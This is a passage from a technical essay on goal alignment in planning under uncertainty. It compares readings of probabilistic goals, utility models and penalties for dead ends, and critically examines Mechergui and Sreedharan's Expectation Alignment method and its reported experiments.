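EXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithms, while PSPACE-complete problems are only widely believed to have none. The proof that goal alignment is at least as hard as planning seems to carry over to uncertain outcomes, since it requires only a user who believes that a single action achieves the whole goal. If it does, goal alignment with fluents and uncertain outcomes is at least as hard as any problem in EXP.

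Checking a plan the user suggests also becomes harder when outcomes are uncertain. The agent has to add up the probabilities of what may be exponentially many courses of events, whereas with certain outcomes it runs through the plan once. PP, the class in the third row, contains problems such as deciding whether most true/false assignments satisfy a logical formula. NPᴾᴾ covers finding the plan as well as checking it.

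In practice, the agent can estimate a plan's chance of success by simulating it many times. By a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 runs give an estimate within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of fluents. PP-completeness applies to comparing the exact probability with the threshold, which matters little if the estimate is well above or below it. Finding a good plan is harder than estimating its chance of success.

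Listing the states doesn't solve this for large problems. The largest of Mechergui and Sreedharan's deterministic test problems had 69 fluents in doubt, which allow about 6 × 10²⁰ combinations. Their later method for MDPs uses linear programs over listed states, and they tested it on grids no larger than 12 by 12.

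## What does it mean to want a goal that can only be reached with some probability?

Planning researchers have no single answer to what an agent should do when a policy reaches the user's goal only with some probability. Let P(π) be the probability that policy π reaches the goal, and P* the highest probability that any policy achieves. These are the main readings of "the user wants this goal".

| Reading | Formula |
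|---|---|
| Reach the goal with certainty | P(π) = 1 |
| Have some chance of reaching it | P(π) > 0 |
| Reach it with probability at least k | P(π) ≥ k |
| Reach it with the highest possible probability | P(π) = P* |
| Balance the goal against its cost | π maximizes E[U(cost, goal reached or not)] |

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) describes someone who has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city but remembers it only on the day of the concert. A private jet would almost certainly get them there in time. A regular airline is much cheaper, but they would have to change planes and might miss the connection. Here are some invented numbers, with a slow bus as a third option.

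| Transport | Chance of arriving in time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jet | 0.99 | 10,000 |
| Airline | 0.8 | 200 |
| Bus | 0.3 | 60 |

None of these is certain to work, so the certainty reading can't help the traveler choose. They all have some chance of working, so they all satisfy P(π) > 0. With k = 0.75, the jet and the airline both qualify, and the traveler can take the airline, which is cheaper. With k = 0.85, only the jet qualifies, so this small increase in k adds 9,800 to the bill. Maximizing the probability also means taking the jet, whatever it costs.

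If the traveler balances the goal against its cost, the choice depends on D, the value they place on being at the concert, in the same currency as the fares. Each option has an expected value of P × D − cost, so the traveler should stay at home if D is below 200, take the bus if it is between 200 and 280, the airline if it is between 280 and about 51,600, and the jet if it is higher. Knowing only that a person wants to be at the concert therefore isn't enough to determine which option they should choose.

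### When the agent cannot try again

The probabilities matter much less if the agent can always try again. If an MDP has finitely many states and the agent can reach the goal from every one of them, some policy reaches it with probability 1. The sand castle builder, for example, can keep building until the castle stands. In such an MDP, P* is 1, so the agent can meet any k, and only the cost is left to compare.

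Kolobov and colleagues call a state a dead end if no policy has any chance of reaching the goal from it. The broken teapot is a dead end for tea, which is why the expected cost was infinite in the cushion example. If every policy risks reaching a dead end, they all have infinite expected cost, and standard methods, which minimize expected cost, can't compare them.

One remedy is to assign a finite penalty D to failure, as in the concert example. But this can rank a state with some chance of reaching the goal below a dead end. Suppose a state allows only one action, which costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The state's expected cost is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε, which is more than the dead end's cost of D. This happens because the agent has to make an attempt that isn't worth making. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent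 give up at any point and take the penalty D.

For an ascent of Everest, where failure may mean death, they treat the penalty for failure, D, as infinite. They then rank policies by their probability of success and break ties by the expected cost of the successful runs. A large enough finite D gives the same policies, but they know of no principled way to choose it. In their tests on 21 problems, D = 500 was always large enough, and planning with it was at least ten times faster than ranking by probability directly.

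If D is too low, the agent can become indifferent to whether it succeeds. In one of their examples, one action reaches the goal half the time and costs 1, while another always reaches it and costs 3. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3. Indifference between them is right for someone who values the goal at exactly 4, but if the designer made up that number, we can't infer anything about the user from the tie.

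Which states are dead ends also depends on the goal. If the robot drops the good leaves but the pot survives, it can still make tea, but not good tea. The true goal includes the stated goal, so every dead end for the stated goal is also one for the true goal, but the true goal may have others. An agent that hasn't yet learned the true goal therefore doesn't know which of its mistakes would be permanent. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes dead ends that no policy can escape from states that are dead ends only under a particular policy. An agent following a user's suggestion may get stuck in a state that a better policy could escape.

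### Trading the goal against its cost

When policies are ranked by probability of success first, cost matters only to break ties. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) compares a policy that succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The Everest rule selects the first policy, and would still do so if the gap in probability were a thousand times smaller.

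GUBS stands for "Goals with Utility-Based Semantics". It gives each run of a policy the utility

U = u(C) + K × [goal reached]

where C is the total cost of the run, u is a bounded function that falls as the cost rises, and the bracket is 1 if the run reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. If K is larger than the whole range of u, every successful run is better than every failed one, however much it costs. This still allows a policy with a slightly lower chance of success to win if it is much cheaper, because each policy produces a mixture of successes and failures.

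In their experiments, Freire and Delgado used u(C) = exp(−0.1 × C), which is about 0.905 at a cost of 1 and practically zero at a cost of 1,000. If failed runs go on forever, and therefore have u = 0, the higher-cost policy is worth 0.90K and the lower-cost one 0.89 × (K + 0.905). The lower-cost policy is better until K reaches about 80. Freire and Delgado also derive a bound that holds whatever the two policies cost. If u ranges from 0 to 1, any K above 89 guarantees that the policy more likely to reach the goal is preferred.

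One test of the criterion involves a swimmer who must cross a river above a waterfall, either by swimming or by walking to a distant bridge. Taking the bridge always succeeds, at a cost of 201. With K = 1, the best policy reached the other side more than 96% of the time at every current strength tested.

The drawback is that the best action depends on how much cost the agent has already accumulated, as well as on the state. With this u, each further unit of cost matters less than the one before, so an agent that has already accumulated a lot of cost gives more weight to reaching the goal and takes fewer risks of missing it. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* describes this dependence on the past as undesirable, though its method can handle it.

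A user can't convey their value of K by naming the goal. Two people who both want to cross the river may have values that differ by a factor of a hundred.

### How much does a goal reveal about utilities?

Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, ask when maximizing the probability of a goal also maximizes expected utility. It always does if there are only two levels of utility, a high one for every outcome that satisfies the goal and a low one for every outcome that doesn't, since then

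EU(π) = low + (high − low) × P(π)

No other kind of utility function guarantees it. If some outcomes that satisfy the goal are better than others, one plan can reach the goal more often than another and still be worse, because it tends to reach the goal in less attractive ways. In the tea example, the goal "tea" fits a user with u = 1, the goal "good tea" fits a user with u = 0, and neither fits a user with u between 0 and 1.

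Haddawy and Hanks extend goals to allow partial satisfaction. If a user wants three library books and one is out on loan, the agent should still bring the other two. If a user wants block B on top of a red block, B on a red block might be worth 1, B on a block of another color 0.7, and anything else 0. The tea example has the same structure, with values of 0, u and 1.

Deadlines work similarly. The utility function gives each delivery time a weight, which starts falling at the deadline and keeps falling until a later horizon, after which delivery is worthless. In one example, two plans each deliver two tons of tomatoes to a warehouse. The first scores 0.970 and the second 0.961, because the second is more likely to be a minute late.

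Haddawy and Hanks keep goals, rather than let the user's utility function be anything, because planners use goals to work out which actions are relevant. With an arbitrary utility function, a planner may have to propose complete plans and score them one by one.

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, give the word "goal" a much weaker meaning. A proposition g is a goal if, for every way b of fixing everything else,

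(g, b) is at least as good as (not g, b)

A monkey with this kind of goal prefers having bananas to not having them, other things being equal. It may still prefer having no bananas to getting bananas and slipping on a peel.

This is probably the best account of what a user's yes means in goal-alignment querying. Someone who says yes to good leaves prefers them if there is a pot of tea either way, but fetching them from the top shelf puts the pot at risk. Wellman and Doyle note that for this reason achieving a goal doesn't always raise expected utility.

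Goals of this kind leave many comparisons open. Four such goals can be met or missed in 16 combinations, which gives 120 pairs to compare. If nothing else differs, the goals determine which combination is better in the 65 pairs where one includes everything in the other. The remaining 55 are still open, such as good leaves in the wrong cup against plain leaves in the right one.

Some fluents matter to the user but aren't goals. Wellman and Doyle give the example of wearing a raincoat, which is good in the rain and a nuisance otherwise, so neither wearing one nor not wearing one is a goal. They suggest describing the outcome in more fundamental terms, such as "I am dry". If a robot asks "Do you want to wear a raincoat?", there may be no correct yes-or-no answer, even if the user knows exactly what they want.

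### Adding up fluents

The simplest way to get from fluents to utilities is to give each fluent f a weight and add up the weights of those that are true:

u(s) = Σ w(f) × [f is true in s]

The expected utility of a policy is then Σ w(f) × P(f), where P(f) is the probability that f is true at the end. The agent needs only one weight per fluent instead of one number per combination of fluents, and it can ask about each fluent separately.

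Giving each goal a constant amount of utility requires assuming additive independence, which means that the user's preferences over gambles depend only on how likely each fluent is by itself, and not on which fluents occur together. Wellman and Doyle think that assigning utility this way goes far beyond what people ordinarily mean by a goal.

An additive utility function fails when two fluents are worth something only together. Haddawy and Hanks use the example of a truck that has to be loaded and fueled by 7 a.m. Suppose one plan does both jobs half the time and neither job the other half. A second plan always does exactly one job, with each job equally likely. Under both plans the truck is loaded with probability 0.5 and fueled with probability 0.5, so an additive utility function gives them the same value, whatever the weights. But if a truck that is both loaded and fueled is worth 1 and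 any other truck is worth 0, the first plan is worth 0.5 and the second is worth 0.

Haddawy and Hanks would make "loaded and fueled" a single goal. Equivalently, one can add a term that counts only when both fluents are true:

u = w₁x + w₂y + w₁₂xy

where x and y are 1 if the truck is loaded and fueled respectively, and 0 otherwise. For the truck, w₁ and w₂ are 0 and w₁₂ is 1. If someone orders two taxis and needs only one, w₁ and w₂ are 1 and w₁₂ is −1. With n fluents there can be up to 2ⁿ − 1 such terms, so the agent has to find out which interactions matter.

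A user can value two outcomes independently even if the agent can't achieve both. Haddawy and Hanks imagine a user who wants the truck clean and at the depot, when the only road there is muddy. The agent may be unable to deliver both, but if the user values each one independently, an additive utility function is still correct, and the mud belongs in the agent's model of the world.

Rewards in an MDP have a similar limitation, since they add up over time. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and the user wants it to turn the same way at both, either left or right. If the reward for a turn depends only on the junction and the direction, then left-left and right-right together earn as much as left-right and right-left together, so the two routes the user accepts can't both score higher than the two the user rejects. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reports a general theorem: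 in any finite environment, no reward function of this kind can express every division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable. In the junction example, adding a fluent that records the first turn would be enough to let rewards express the user's goal.

### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

Goals and utilities turn out to be closer than this suggests if the goal itself can be uncertain. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, start by scaling utilities to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The utility of an outcome x can then be read as the probability that x is at least as good as some random target T:

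u(x) = P(x meets T)

If the target T is independent of the policy's outcome, the policy's expected utility is the probability that the outcome meets the target. In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) prove a similar result for Savage's theory, in which the probabilities are the person's own degrees of belief. They conclude that nobody could tell whether someone who satisfies Savage's axioms is maximizing expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target.

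For a user with u = 0.95, the target is "any tea" with probability 0.95 and "good tea" with probability 0.05. Plain tea meets the target with probability 0.95, while going to the top shelf meets it with probability 0.8, because good tea satisfies either target and a broken pot satisfies neither. Maximizing the probability of success now gives the right answer, which it couldn't do with a fixed goal.

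The two kinds of uncertainty need to be kept separate in goal alignment, although merging them is tempting because the agent is uncertain about the goal anyway. If 95% of users don't care about the leaves (u = 1) and 5% would pour plain tea away (u = 0), a robot that hasn't asked anything should make plain tea for a random user. Its expected utility is then 0.95, the same as for the single user with u = 0.95. Asking one question about the leaves would raise the expected utility for the random user to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99. The question wouldn't help with the single user, because the robot already knows their u.

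It is also unclear what the random target is supposed to be. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest, among other things, the value of walking away from the decision, or a standard that the person knows only imperfectly. They admit that they find none of their suggestions completely convincing.

### Why a threshold may not carry over

Suppose a user has u = 0.6. If the alternative is plain tea, the lowest probability of good tea they would accept equals u, so it is also 0.6. The robot might then record the user's goal as "good tea with probability at least 0.6", which is the P(π) ≥ k reading with k taken from the user.

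Then someone buys a decent blend, which the robot can reach safely and the user values at 0.9. The lowest acceptable probability of good tea is now 0.9. The user values good tea, plain tea and no tea the same as before, but now has a better safe option. A robot that still uses the old threshold of 0.6 will go to the top shelf, where it succeeds with probability 0.8, and the user loses 0.1 in expected utility.

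More generally, let a be the value of the best safe alternative and f the value of what is left after a failed attempt. The lowest acceptable probability is

q = (a − f) / (1 − f)

The table applies this to the same user in different kitchens.

| Situation | a | f | Lowest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tea is the alternative | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The decent blend is available | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
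| There are no leaves except the good ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The pot survives a fall, so plain tea is still possible | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A falling tin would also smash an heirloom | 0.6 | −3 | 0.9 |

A fixed threshold can make the robot too cautious as well as too bold. If the good leaves are the only ones in the house and the robot can get them down half the time, a threshold of 0.6 stops it from trying, even though the user would lose nothing if it failed.

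The user's answer is still useful if the robot also records the alternative and the consequences of failure. It can then infer that u = 0.6 and calculate a new threshold for each kitchen. Thresholds also make sense when meant to hold regardless of the alternatives, as a legal limit on risk might be. Freire and Delgado mention earlier work of this kind, in which the user sets the highest acceptable probability of entering a dangerous state and the planner does as well as it can within that limit.

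A user's utilities can change too. Bordley and LiCalzi observe that people often raise their targets when a promising option appears and lower them when their prospects are poor. Plain tea may seem worse once there is a decent blend in the house. The robot could check by asking the user to choose again between plain tea and the top shelf, with the blend excluded. If the lowest acceptable probability is still 0.6, only the alternatives have changed, not the user's utilities.

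The same problem could affect Mechergui and Sreedharan's later method for MDPs, because it describes what the user wants as limits on occupancy frequency, a measure of how often a policy visits a state.

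## Can the agent ask which states to reach and which to avoid?

The agent can ask this using Expectation Alignment, a method Mechergui and Sreedharan designed for MDPs in which the user writes a reward function instead of stating a goal and suggesting a plan. They treat the reward function as an instruction. The user has some behavior in mind and writes rewards that they believe will produce it, so the agent tries to infer that behavior from the rewards.

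Mechergui and Sreedharan see two problems with having the user describe the behavior directly. A full list of what should happen in every state may be very long, while a reward function can be a few lines of code. People also leave out whatever they think is impossible, so someone who believes a robot can't jump onto the table won't tell it not to.

### Counting visits

The method describes behavior by how often a policy visits each state. The occupancy frequency of a state s is

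x(s) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s at step t)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later visits count for less. If each state has a reward, the value of a policy is the sum of x(s) × r(s) over all states.

Suppose the robot goes to the top shelf in one step, and the kitchen then stays as it is. With γ = 0.9, the frequencies are as follows.

| State | x(s) | (1 − γ) × x(s) |
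|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.10 |
| Good tea | 7.2 | 0.72 |
| Broken teapot | 1.8 | 0.18 |

Under Mechergui and Sreedharan's equations, these frequencies can exceed 1, although the paper says they lie between 0 and 1, like long-run probabilities. Each state's frequency equals γ times the flow into it from all states, including itself, plus 1 for the start state. The total X therefore satisfies X = 1 + γX, so X = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. Multiplying each frequency by 1 − γ, as in the last column, puts them all between 0 and 1.

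Even then, a state's frequency depends on when the agent reaches it, not only on the probability of reaching it. Suppose a slower policy always produces good tea but takes four steps. Its rescaled frequency for good tea is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the user's requirement were "at least 0.7", the agent would reject this policy and accept the one that breaks the teapot one time in five.

### When is a reward function wrong?

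An expectation set is a list of requirements, each of which limits x, the total frequency of some set of states. "Never break the teapot" becomes x(broken teapot) = 0, and "make good tea" might become x(good tea) > 0. The limits can also use other numbers. Mechergui and Sreedharan think requirements of this form are general enough to represent what people expect, though they don't think people have such numbers in their heads.

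A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy the user thinks the agent might choose would meet all the requirements in the human's model. A human-sufficient reward function is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the agent's model breaks a requirement in that model. As with misaligned goals, this holds even if the agent would have chosen a different policy.

The agent has to find a policy that, in its own model, meets the expectation set, or recognize that no such policy exists. The definition of misspecification doesn't cover a reward function that already fails in the human's model, and Mechergui and Sreedharan explicitly exclude bugs in the reward code.

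### Two switches

They prove that sometimes no reward function is correct in both models. For example, suppose a robot can press one of two switches, after which it can't act again. One switch leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The user wants the robot to reach the safe state and never the unsafe one, but believes that the left switch is safe when the safe one is actually on the right.

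Suppose rewards are assigned to the act of pressing a switch. A human-sufficient reward function must then give a higher reward for pressing the left switch than the right. But a robot that maximizes this reward presses the left switch and ends up in the unsafe state. Any reward function that would make it press the right switch looks wrong to the user.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that looking for one true reward function makes no sense, because only the expectations carry over from one model to the other. They raise this as an objection to inverse reward design, a method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that treats the written reward function as evidence about a true one.

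The example works only if the user can't reward the safe state itself. If they can, a reward of 1 for being in it is right in both models. The user expects the robot to press the left switch and it presses the right one, but it still ends up where they wanted. *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (Sreedharan and Mechergui, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, attaches rewards to states and sketches a different proof. There, the agent risks slipping into forbidden states if it heads for the wrong goal states, and which ones are wrong depends on the model. A large enough penalty on the forbidden states solves this problem too.

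If rewards belong to states, the user has only one goal state, and each model has a policy that meets the user's expectations, there is always a reward function that is right in both models. One such function gives the goal state a reward of 1 and each forbidden state a penalty so large that even the smallest chance of a visit outweighs everything the agent could gain. Every optimal policy then avoids the forbidden states and reaches the goal.

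With two goal states, the theorem does hold for rewards on states. Suppose a robot has to visit the kitchen and the study, and the door between them opens only one way. The user thinks the robot will enter the kitchen first, where it can stay or move on to the study for good. To make sure it moves on, they have to give the study a higher reward than the kitchen. But the robot actually enters the study first, and the door leads to the kitchen, so the kitchen needs the higher reward. No reward function can do both, but a robot that knew it had to visit both rooms could do so whichever way the door opened.

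### From rewards to candidate states

The only requirements the algorithm handles are forbidden states, where x(s) = 0, and goal states, where x(s) > 0. It assumes that the agent knows the user's model. It also assumes that the user expects the agent to choose an optimal policy for the rewards but doesn't know which one.

If an optimal policy in the human's model visits a state, that state can't be forbidden, because the reward function would then not be human-sufficient. If an optimal policy skips a state, that state can't be a goal state, for the same reason. So the agent can compute two sets from the human's model:

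- the candidate forbidden states, which no optimal policy visits;
- the candidate goal states, which every optimal policy visits.

These sets play the role that the expected state E played in the deterministic method. They contain every state the user might care about, and usually many others. The agent never has to ask about states that some optimal policies visit and others skip.

The agent can't reliably treat states with high rewards as goals and states with low rewards as forbidden, because people also use rewards to hint at how to do a task. A high reward may mark a step on the way that the user doesn't care about in itself. People may also give no reward to a state that they think the agent is bound to reach.

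To find the candidates, the agent solves a series of linear programs, problems that maximize a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The variables are the frequencies x(s, a) with which the agent takes action a in state s. The first program finds V*, the highest value any policy can achieve in the human's model. Two more follow for each state s:

1. Among the policies with value V*, find one that visits s as often as possible. If even this policy has x(s) = 0, then s is a candidate forbidden state.
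2. Look for a policy with value V* and x(s) = 0. If there isn't one, s is a candidate goal state.

In the tea example, suppose the user wrongly believes that the top shelf is completely safe, and gives a reward of 1 for good tea and 0 for everything else. Every optimal policy in the user's model then goes to the top shelf. The candidate goal states are the start and good tea, and the candidate forbidden states are plain tea and the broken teapot.

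### From candidate states to questions

The agent now switches to its own model and looks for a policy that visits every candidate goal state and no candidate forbidden state. Each requirement gets a nonnegative slack variable d, meant to measure how badly the policy breaks it. Another linear program minimizes the total slack.

If the total slack is 0, the agent returns the policy without asking anything. Otherwise, for every state with positive slack, it asks the user "do I need to avoid this state?" or "do I need to visit it?". The agent makes the requirement strict if the user says yes and drops it if they say no. It then solves the program again, and repeats these steps until it finds a policy that needs no slack or until no policy can meet the strict requirements. The process must end because there are only finitely many states to ask about.

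In the published version, the constraints for the candidate states are

- forbidden: x(s) − d = 0
- goal: x(s) + d ≥ 0

The second constraint has no effect. Neither x(s) nor d can be negative, so it holds even if the agent never visits s. Once the user confirms a goal state, the constraint becomes x(s) ≥ 0, which also always holds. As printed, the algorithm would let an agent that can wait in its start state wait there forever. Waiting would break none of the constraints, so the agent would have no reason to ask anything. The paper's proof assumes that an unreachable goal state needs positive slack, so the authors' program presumably used a stricter constraint.

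The obvious fix is x(s) + d ≥ ε, where ε is a small positive number, since linear programs can't express "greater than 0" exactly. But ε is then itself a threshold. With γ = 0.9, a state that the agent is certain to pass through once, at step 50, has a frequency of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. If ε were 0.01, the agent would conclude that it couldn't reach this state. So ε has to be very small, and the method relies on the solver's precision.

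Minimizing the total slack also doesn't necessarily minimize the number of questions. Suppose one route visits a single doubtful state with frequency 0.9, and another visits three doubtful states with frequency 0.1 each. The program picks the second route because its total is 0.3, and the agent asks three questions when one might have been enough. The deterministic method was at least meant to put the most valuable question first. Expectation Alignment doesn't estimate how likely the user is to care about a state.

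### What happens to the odds?

Whether a policy meets a requirement of the form x(s) = 0 or x(s) > 0 depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. A 0.8 chance of good tea and a 0.01 chance both count as reaching good tea. Probabilities in the human's model still help determine which policies are optimal in that model, but the agent can't use probabilities in its own model to tell acceptable policies from unacceptable ones.

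Suppose the user knows that going to the top shelf breaks the teapot one time in five. They assign rewards of 1 to good tea, 0.5 to plain tea and 0 to a broken teapot. The top shelf is then the only optimal choice in the user's model. The broken teapot becomes a candidate *goal* state because every optimal policy sometimes reaches it.

Now suppose the robot's gripper is worn, and the robot knows it will succeed only one time in a hundred. Going to the top shelf still reaches both candidate outcomes with non-zero frequency and avoids plain tea. With a small enough ε, the robot asks nothing and breaks the teapot 99 times out of 100. But a robot with a perfect gripper can't reach the broken teapot by going to the top shelf, so it has to ask the user whether the teapot needs to be broken.

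Although the method is lax about goals, it rejects any plan that carries even a tiny risk of reaching a forbidden state. Take the user who believes that the top shelf is completely safe, and suppose the real risk to the teapot is one in a million. A broken teapot is now a candidate forbidden state, so the robot asks whether it needs to avoid breaking the teapot, and the user says yes. The robot then finds that it can't make good tea without some risk to the teapot, so it asks whether it needs to make good tea. If the user says yes again, it reports that there is no solution. Nearly everyone would accept a risk this small, but the robot's questions give the user no way to say so.

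The user might be happy with either good or plain tea, but the algorithm can't represent that because it looks only for limits on the frequencies of single states. The expectation set allows a limit on the combined frequency of both kinds of tea.

Expectation Alignment also discards information that the reward function may contain. Suppose the user assigns 1 to good tea, 0.95 to plain tea and 0 to a broken teapot, and these numbers are their actual utilities. A robot that maximized expected reward using the right odds would correctly choose plain tea. Expectation Alignment uses the numbers only to find the candidate states, and ignores them even when choosing among several policies that meet every requirement.

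Mechergui and Sreedharan have reason to distrust the rewards, because people often choose them to steer the agent. Someone who gives 1 to good tea and 0 to everything else may only mean "go to the top shelf". The rewards alone don't show whether the user meant to steer the agent or to say how much each outcome is worth, so the agent can go wrong by either maximizing or ignoring them.

The agent could use more of the information about probabilities within the same framework. For each state, it already computes the highest frequency with which any optimal policy in the human's model visits that state, and a similar program would compute the lowest. Suppose the agent finds a policy in its own model that keeps every state's frequency between these two limits. That policy meets every requirement the human could have about single states, including numerical ones, because every optimal policy in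 the human's model meets those requirements too.

The robot with the worn gripper would then fail the test because it would break the teapot far more often than the user expected. The comparison would make sense only if the two models used the same discount factor, although Mechergui and Sreedharan allow different ones. Like any fixed threshold, the limits would also fail to account for how the risk a user accepts depends on the alternatives.

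### Visiting both states, but never together

The requirements are also separate. Suppose the user wants the robot to fetch leaves from the pantry and a cup from the dining room. In the user's model, the robot visits both rooms on one trip, so both are candidate goal states. In reality, each door locks behind the robot, so it can visit only one room.

The linear program can still satisfy both requirements with a policy that sends the robot to the dining room in half the runs and to the pantry in the other half. Both rooms then have non-zero frequencies, so the robot asks nothing, and it always comes back missing either the cup or the leaves. Mechergui and Sreedharan define a policy as a rule that assigns one action to each state, which excludes random choices, but the solution of a linear program with extra constraints may require them. Even without random choices, a slippery floor that sends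 the robot left or right at random would have the same effect.

Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that states can record what has already happened, which they propose for users who want visits in a certain order. The same idea works here if the state includes which rooms the robot has visited, because the robot can then be required to reach a state where it has been to both. But each room on record doubles the number of states, so ten rooms would multiply it by 1,024.

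### Users who don't optimize perfectly

So far the user has expected the agent to choose an optimal policy. In an appendix, Mechergui and Sreedharan relax this with a noisy-rational model, in which the probability that the user has policy π in mind is

p(π) ∝ exp(β × V(π))

where V(π) is the policy's value in the human's model. A higher β makes the user more likely to think of a good policy, and with β = 0 every policy is equally likely. The agent considers all policies above some probability, which amounts to considering all policies above some value.

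The candidate sets must now be larger. The user may have any one of these policies in mind, so a state is a candidate goal if at least one policy visits it, and a candidate forbidden state if at least one avoids it. A state that some policies visit and others avoid is in both sets. No policy can do both, so the agent has to ask the user about that state. With many reasonable policies, it may have to ask about most of the states.

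The printed test for goal states also contains a mistake. It counts s as a candidate if a linear program has a solution, but none of the program's constraints involve s, so every state gets the same result. The agent should instead check whether the solution visits s.

It is also unclear how to choose the minimum probability. A 12 by 12 grid with four moves per cell has 4¹⁴⁴ policies, or about 5 × 10⁸⁶, so even the most likely one may have a tiny probability. The reported tests use the version with perfectly optimal policies.

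### What the tests found

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid, each in four sizes, with five random problems per size. The user wanted the robot to reach one goal state and avoid some randomly chosen states. The program looked up the answer to each question, so again no people took part. These are the results for the largest grids.

| Domain | What the human gets wrong | Grid | Average questions | Seconds | Expectations broken by simplified inverse reward design |
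|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | The robot can use a movable walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Where the obstacles are | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6 |
| Four Rooms | Which doors the robot can use | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1 |
| Puddle | Where the different kinds of terrain are | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | Which paths are open | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.42 |

The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.25 across the grids. The authors compare these averages with the number of states, which is the most questions the agent could ask, and the averages are far lower. But this is a weak standard, since the agent can rule out some states before it starts. The number of candidate states would be a better comparison, but the authors don't report it.

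A larger grid didn't always require more questions. In the Puddle domain, the average number of questions fell from 5 on the 7 by 7 grid to 2.44 on the 11 by 11 grid. As in the deterministic tests, where the human's model is wrong probably matters more than how large the problem is.

The authors say that they generated five problems for each size, but the reported averages of 14.25 and 4.44 are impossible for five whole numbers. An average of 14.25 would fit four problems, and 4.44 would fit nine. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the program failed on some problems and the authors left them out, the averages could be too favorable.

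Most of the time probably went into finding the candidates. If each cell is one state, this step requires 288 linear programs for a 12 by 12 grid. Solving the grid once for the inverse reward design comparison took about 0.73 seconds, so 288 similar programs would take about 210 of the 225 seconds.

The first competitor was minimax-regret querying, which chooses questions to limit the worst possible loss. It didn't solve any problem within 30 minutes. Mechergui and Sreedharan had marked every feature of the problem as uncertain, and they attribute the failure to the exponential number of policies the method has to compute. That is hard to reconcile with its failure on the smallest maze, which has only nine cells. If each cell counted as one feature, there would be 512 combinations. Solving this maze once took 25 milliseconds, so solving it for every combination would take about 13 seconds.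 There may have been more features than that, or the program may have been slow for another reason. The result doesn't show how many questions minimax-regret querying would have needed.

The other competitor was a simplified form of inverse reward design. The original computes a probability distribution over the reward functions the user might have meant. *Risk averse batch active inverse reward design* uses such a distribution to choose a cautious policy, and updates the distribution in batches as the agent meets new environments.

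Mechergui and Sreedharan did not compute the distribution because doing so takes a lot of computation. Instead, they gave the competing method their own candidate sets, assigned a high reward to every candidate goal state and a negative reward to every candidate forbidden state, and solved for the best policy. On average, this policy broke between 0.9 and 6 of the user's expectations.

This comparison is weak evidence about inverse reward design. Without the distribution, the competitor can't identify which of its rewards are doubtful, so it can't treat them cautiously. It also can't ask questions, while Expectation Alignment keeps asking until it has a policy that meets the user's expectations or determines that it can't find one. The test mainly shows that the agent can't reliably satisfy the user by treating every candidate as something the user really wants.

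The two-switch theorem doesn't explain the competitor's failures either. The tests used rewards on states and a single goal state. In that case, if each model has a policy that satisfies the user, one reward function is right in both models. The competitor failed because it didn't have that reward function.

### Later work

Sikes and Sreedharan study deterministic planning problems and don't use expectation sets. When they asked language models to name the user's hidden goals without telling the models to ask questions first, none of the models asked any. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the stronger models, named all the hidden goals and nothing else in 56% of the problems in the Rovers domain, but in only 15% in the Satellite domain. Telling the models to ask questions helped a great deal in some domains. Another language model answered the questions in place of the human.

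Tulli and colleagues also use MDPs and yes-or-no questions about states. Their user gives the agent a goal instead of writing a reward function, and the agent looks for states the user wants it to pass through on the way. Because every successful run has to pass through all of these states, the method wouldn't send the robot to the dining room in half the runs and the pantry in the other half. It also doesn't require exact knowledge of the human's model, which Expectation Alignment needs to find any candidate states.

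## How few questions suffice when the human's model is unknown?

Tulli and colleagues start with goals that people don't mention because they expect them to be met anyway. In their example, a tourist asks an agent for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to travel above ground, across the river and through the city center, which they also want to see. They don't mention the center because they think every route goes through it. Because some roads are closed, the agent would send them by metro, and they would reach the museum without seeing the center.

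A bottleneck state lies on every route to the goal that has any chance of happening under some policy. In the tourist's model, crossing the river and being in the center are both bottlenecks. Tulli and colleagues assume that anything the user wants but hasn't said is a bottleneck in the human's model, and they call these wanted bottlenecks implicit subgoals. The user may want all, some or none of the bottlenecks. The human's model and the agent's model share the same states, start and goal, and differ only in where actions can lead.

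This covers only places the user wants to visit. A tourist who hates being underground and has never heard of the metro won't think to rule it out, and the agent has no way to ask about it. Expectation Alignment could at least represent the wish to avoid being underground as a forbidden state.

### Finding candidates in many possible models

The agent doesn't know what the tourist believes, but it has a set of models that the tourist might have. The set can be infinite, because probabilities can take any value. To make it finite, Tulli and colleagues use all-outcomes determinization, which turns each possible outcome of an action into a separate action that always has that outcome. If a bus usually goes through the center but sometimes takes the ring road, the new model contains two buses, one for each route, and the tourist can choose between them. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) used the same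 technique in their planner, FF-Replan.

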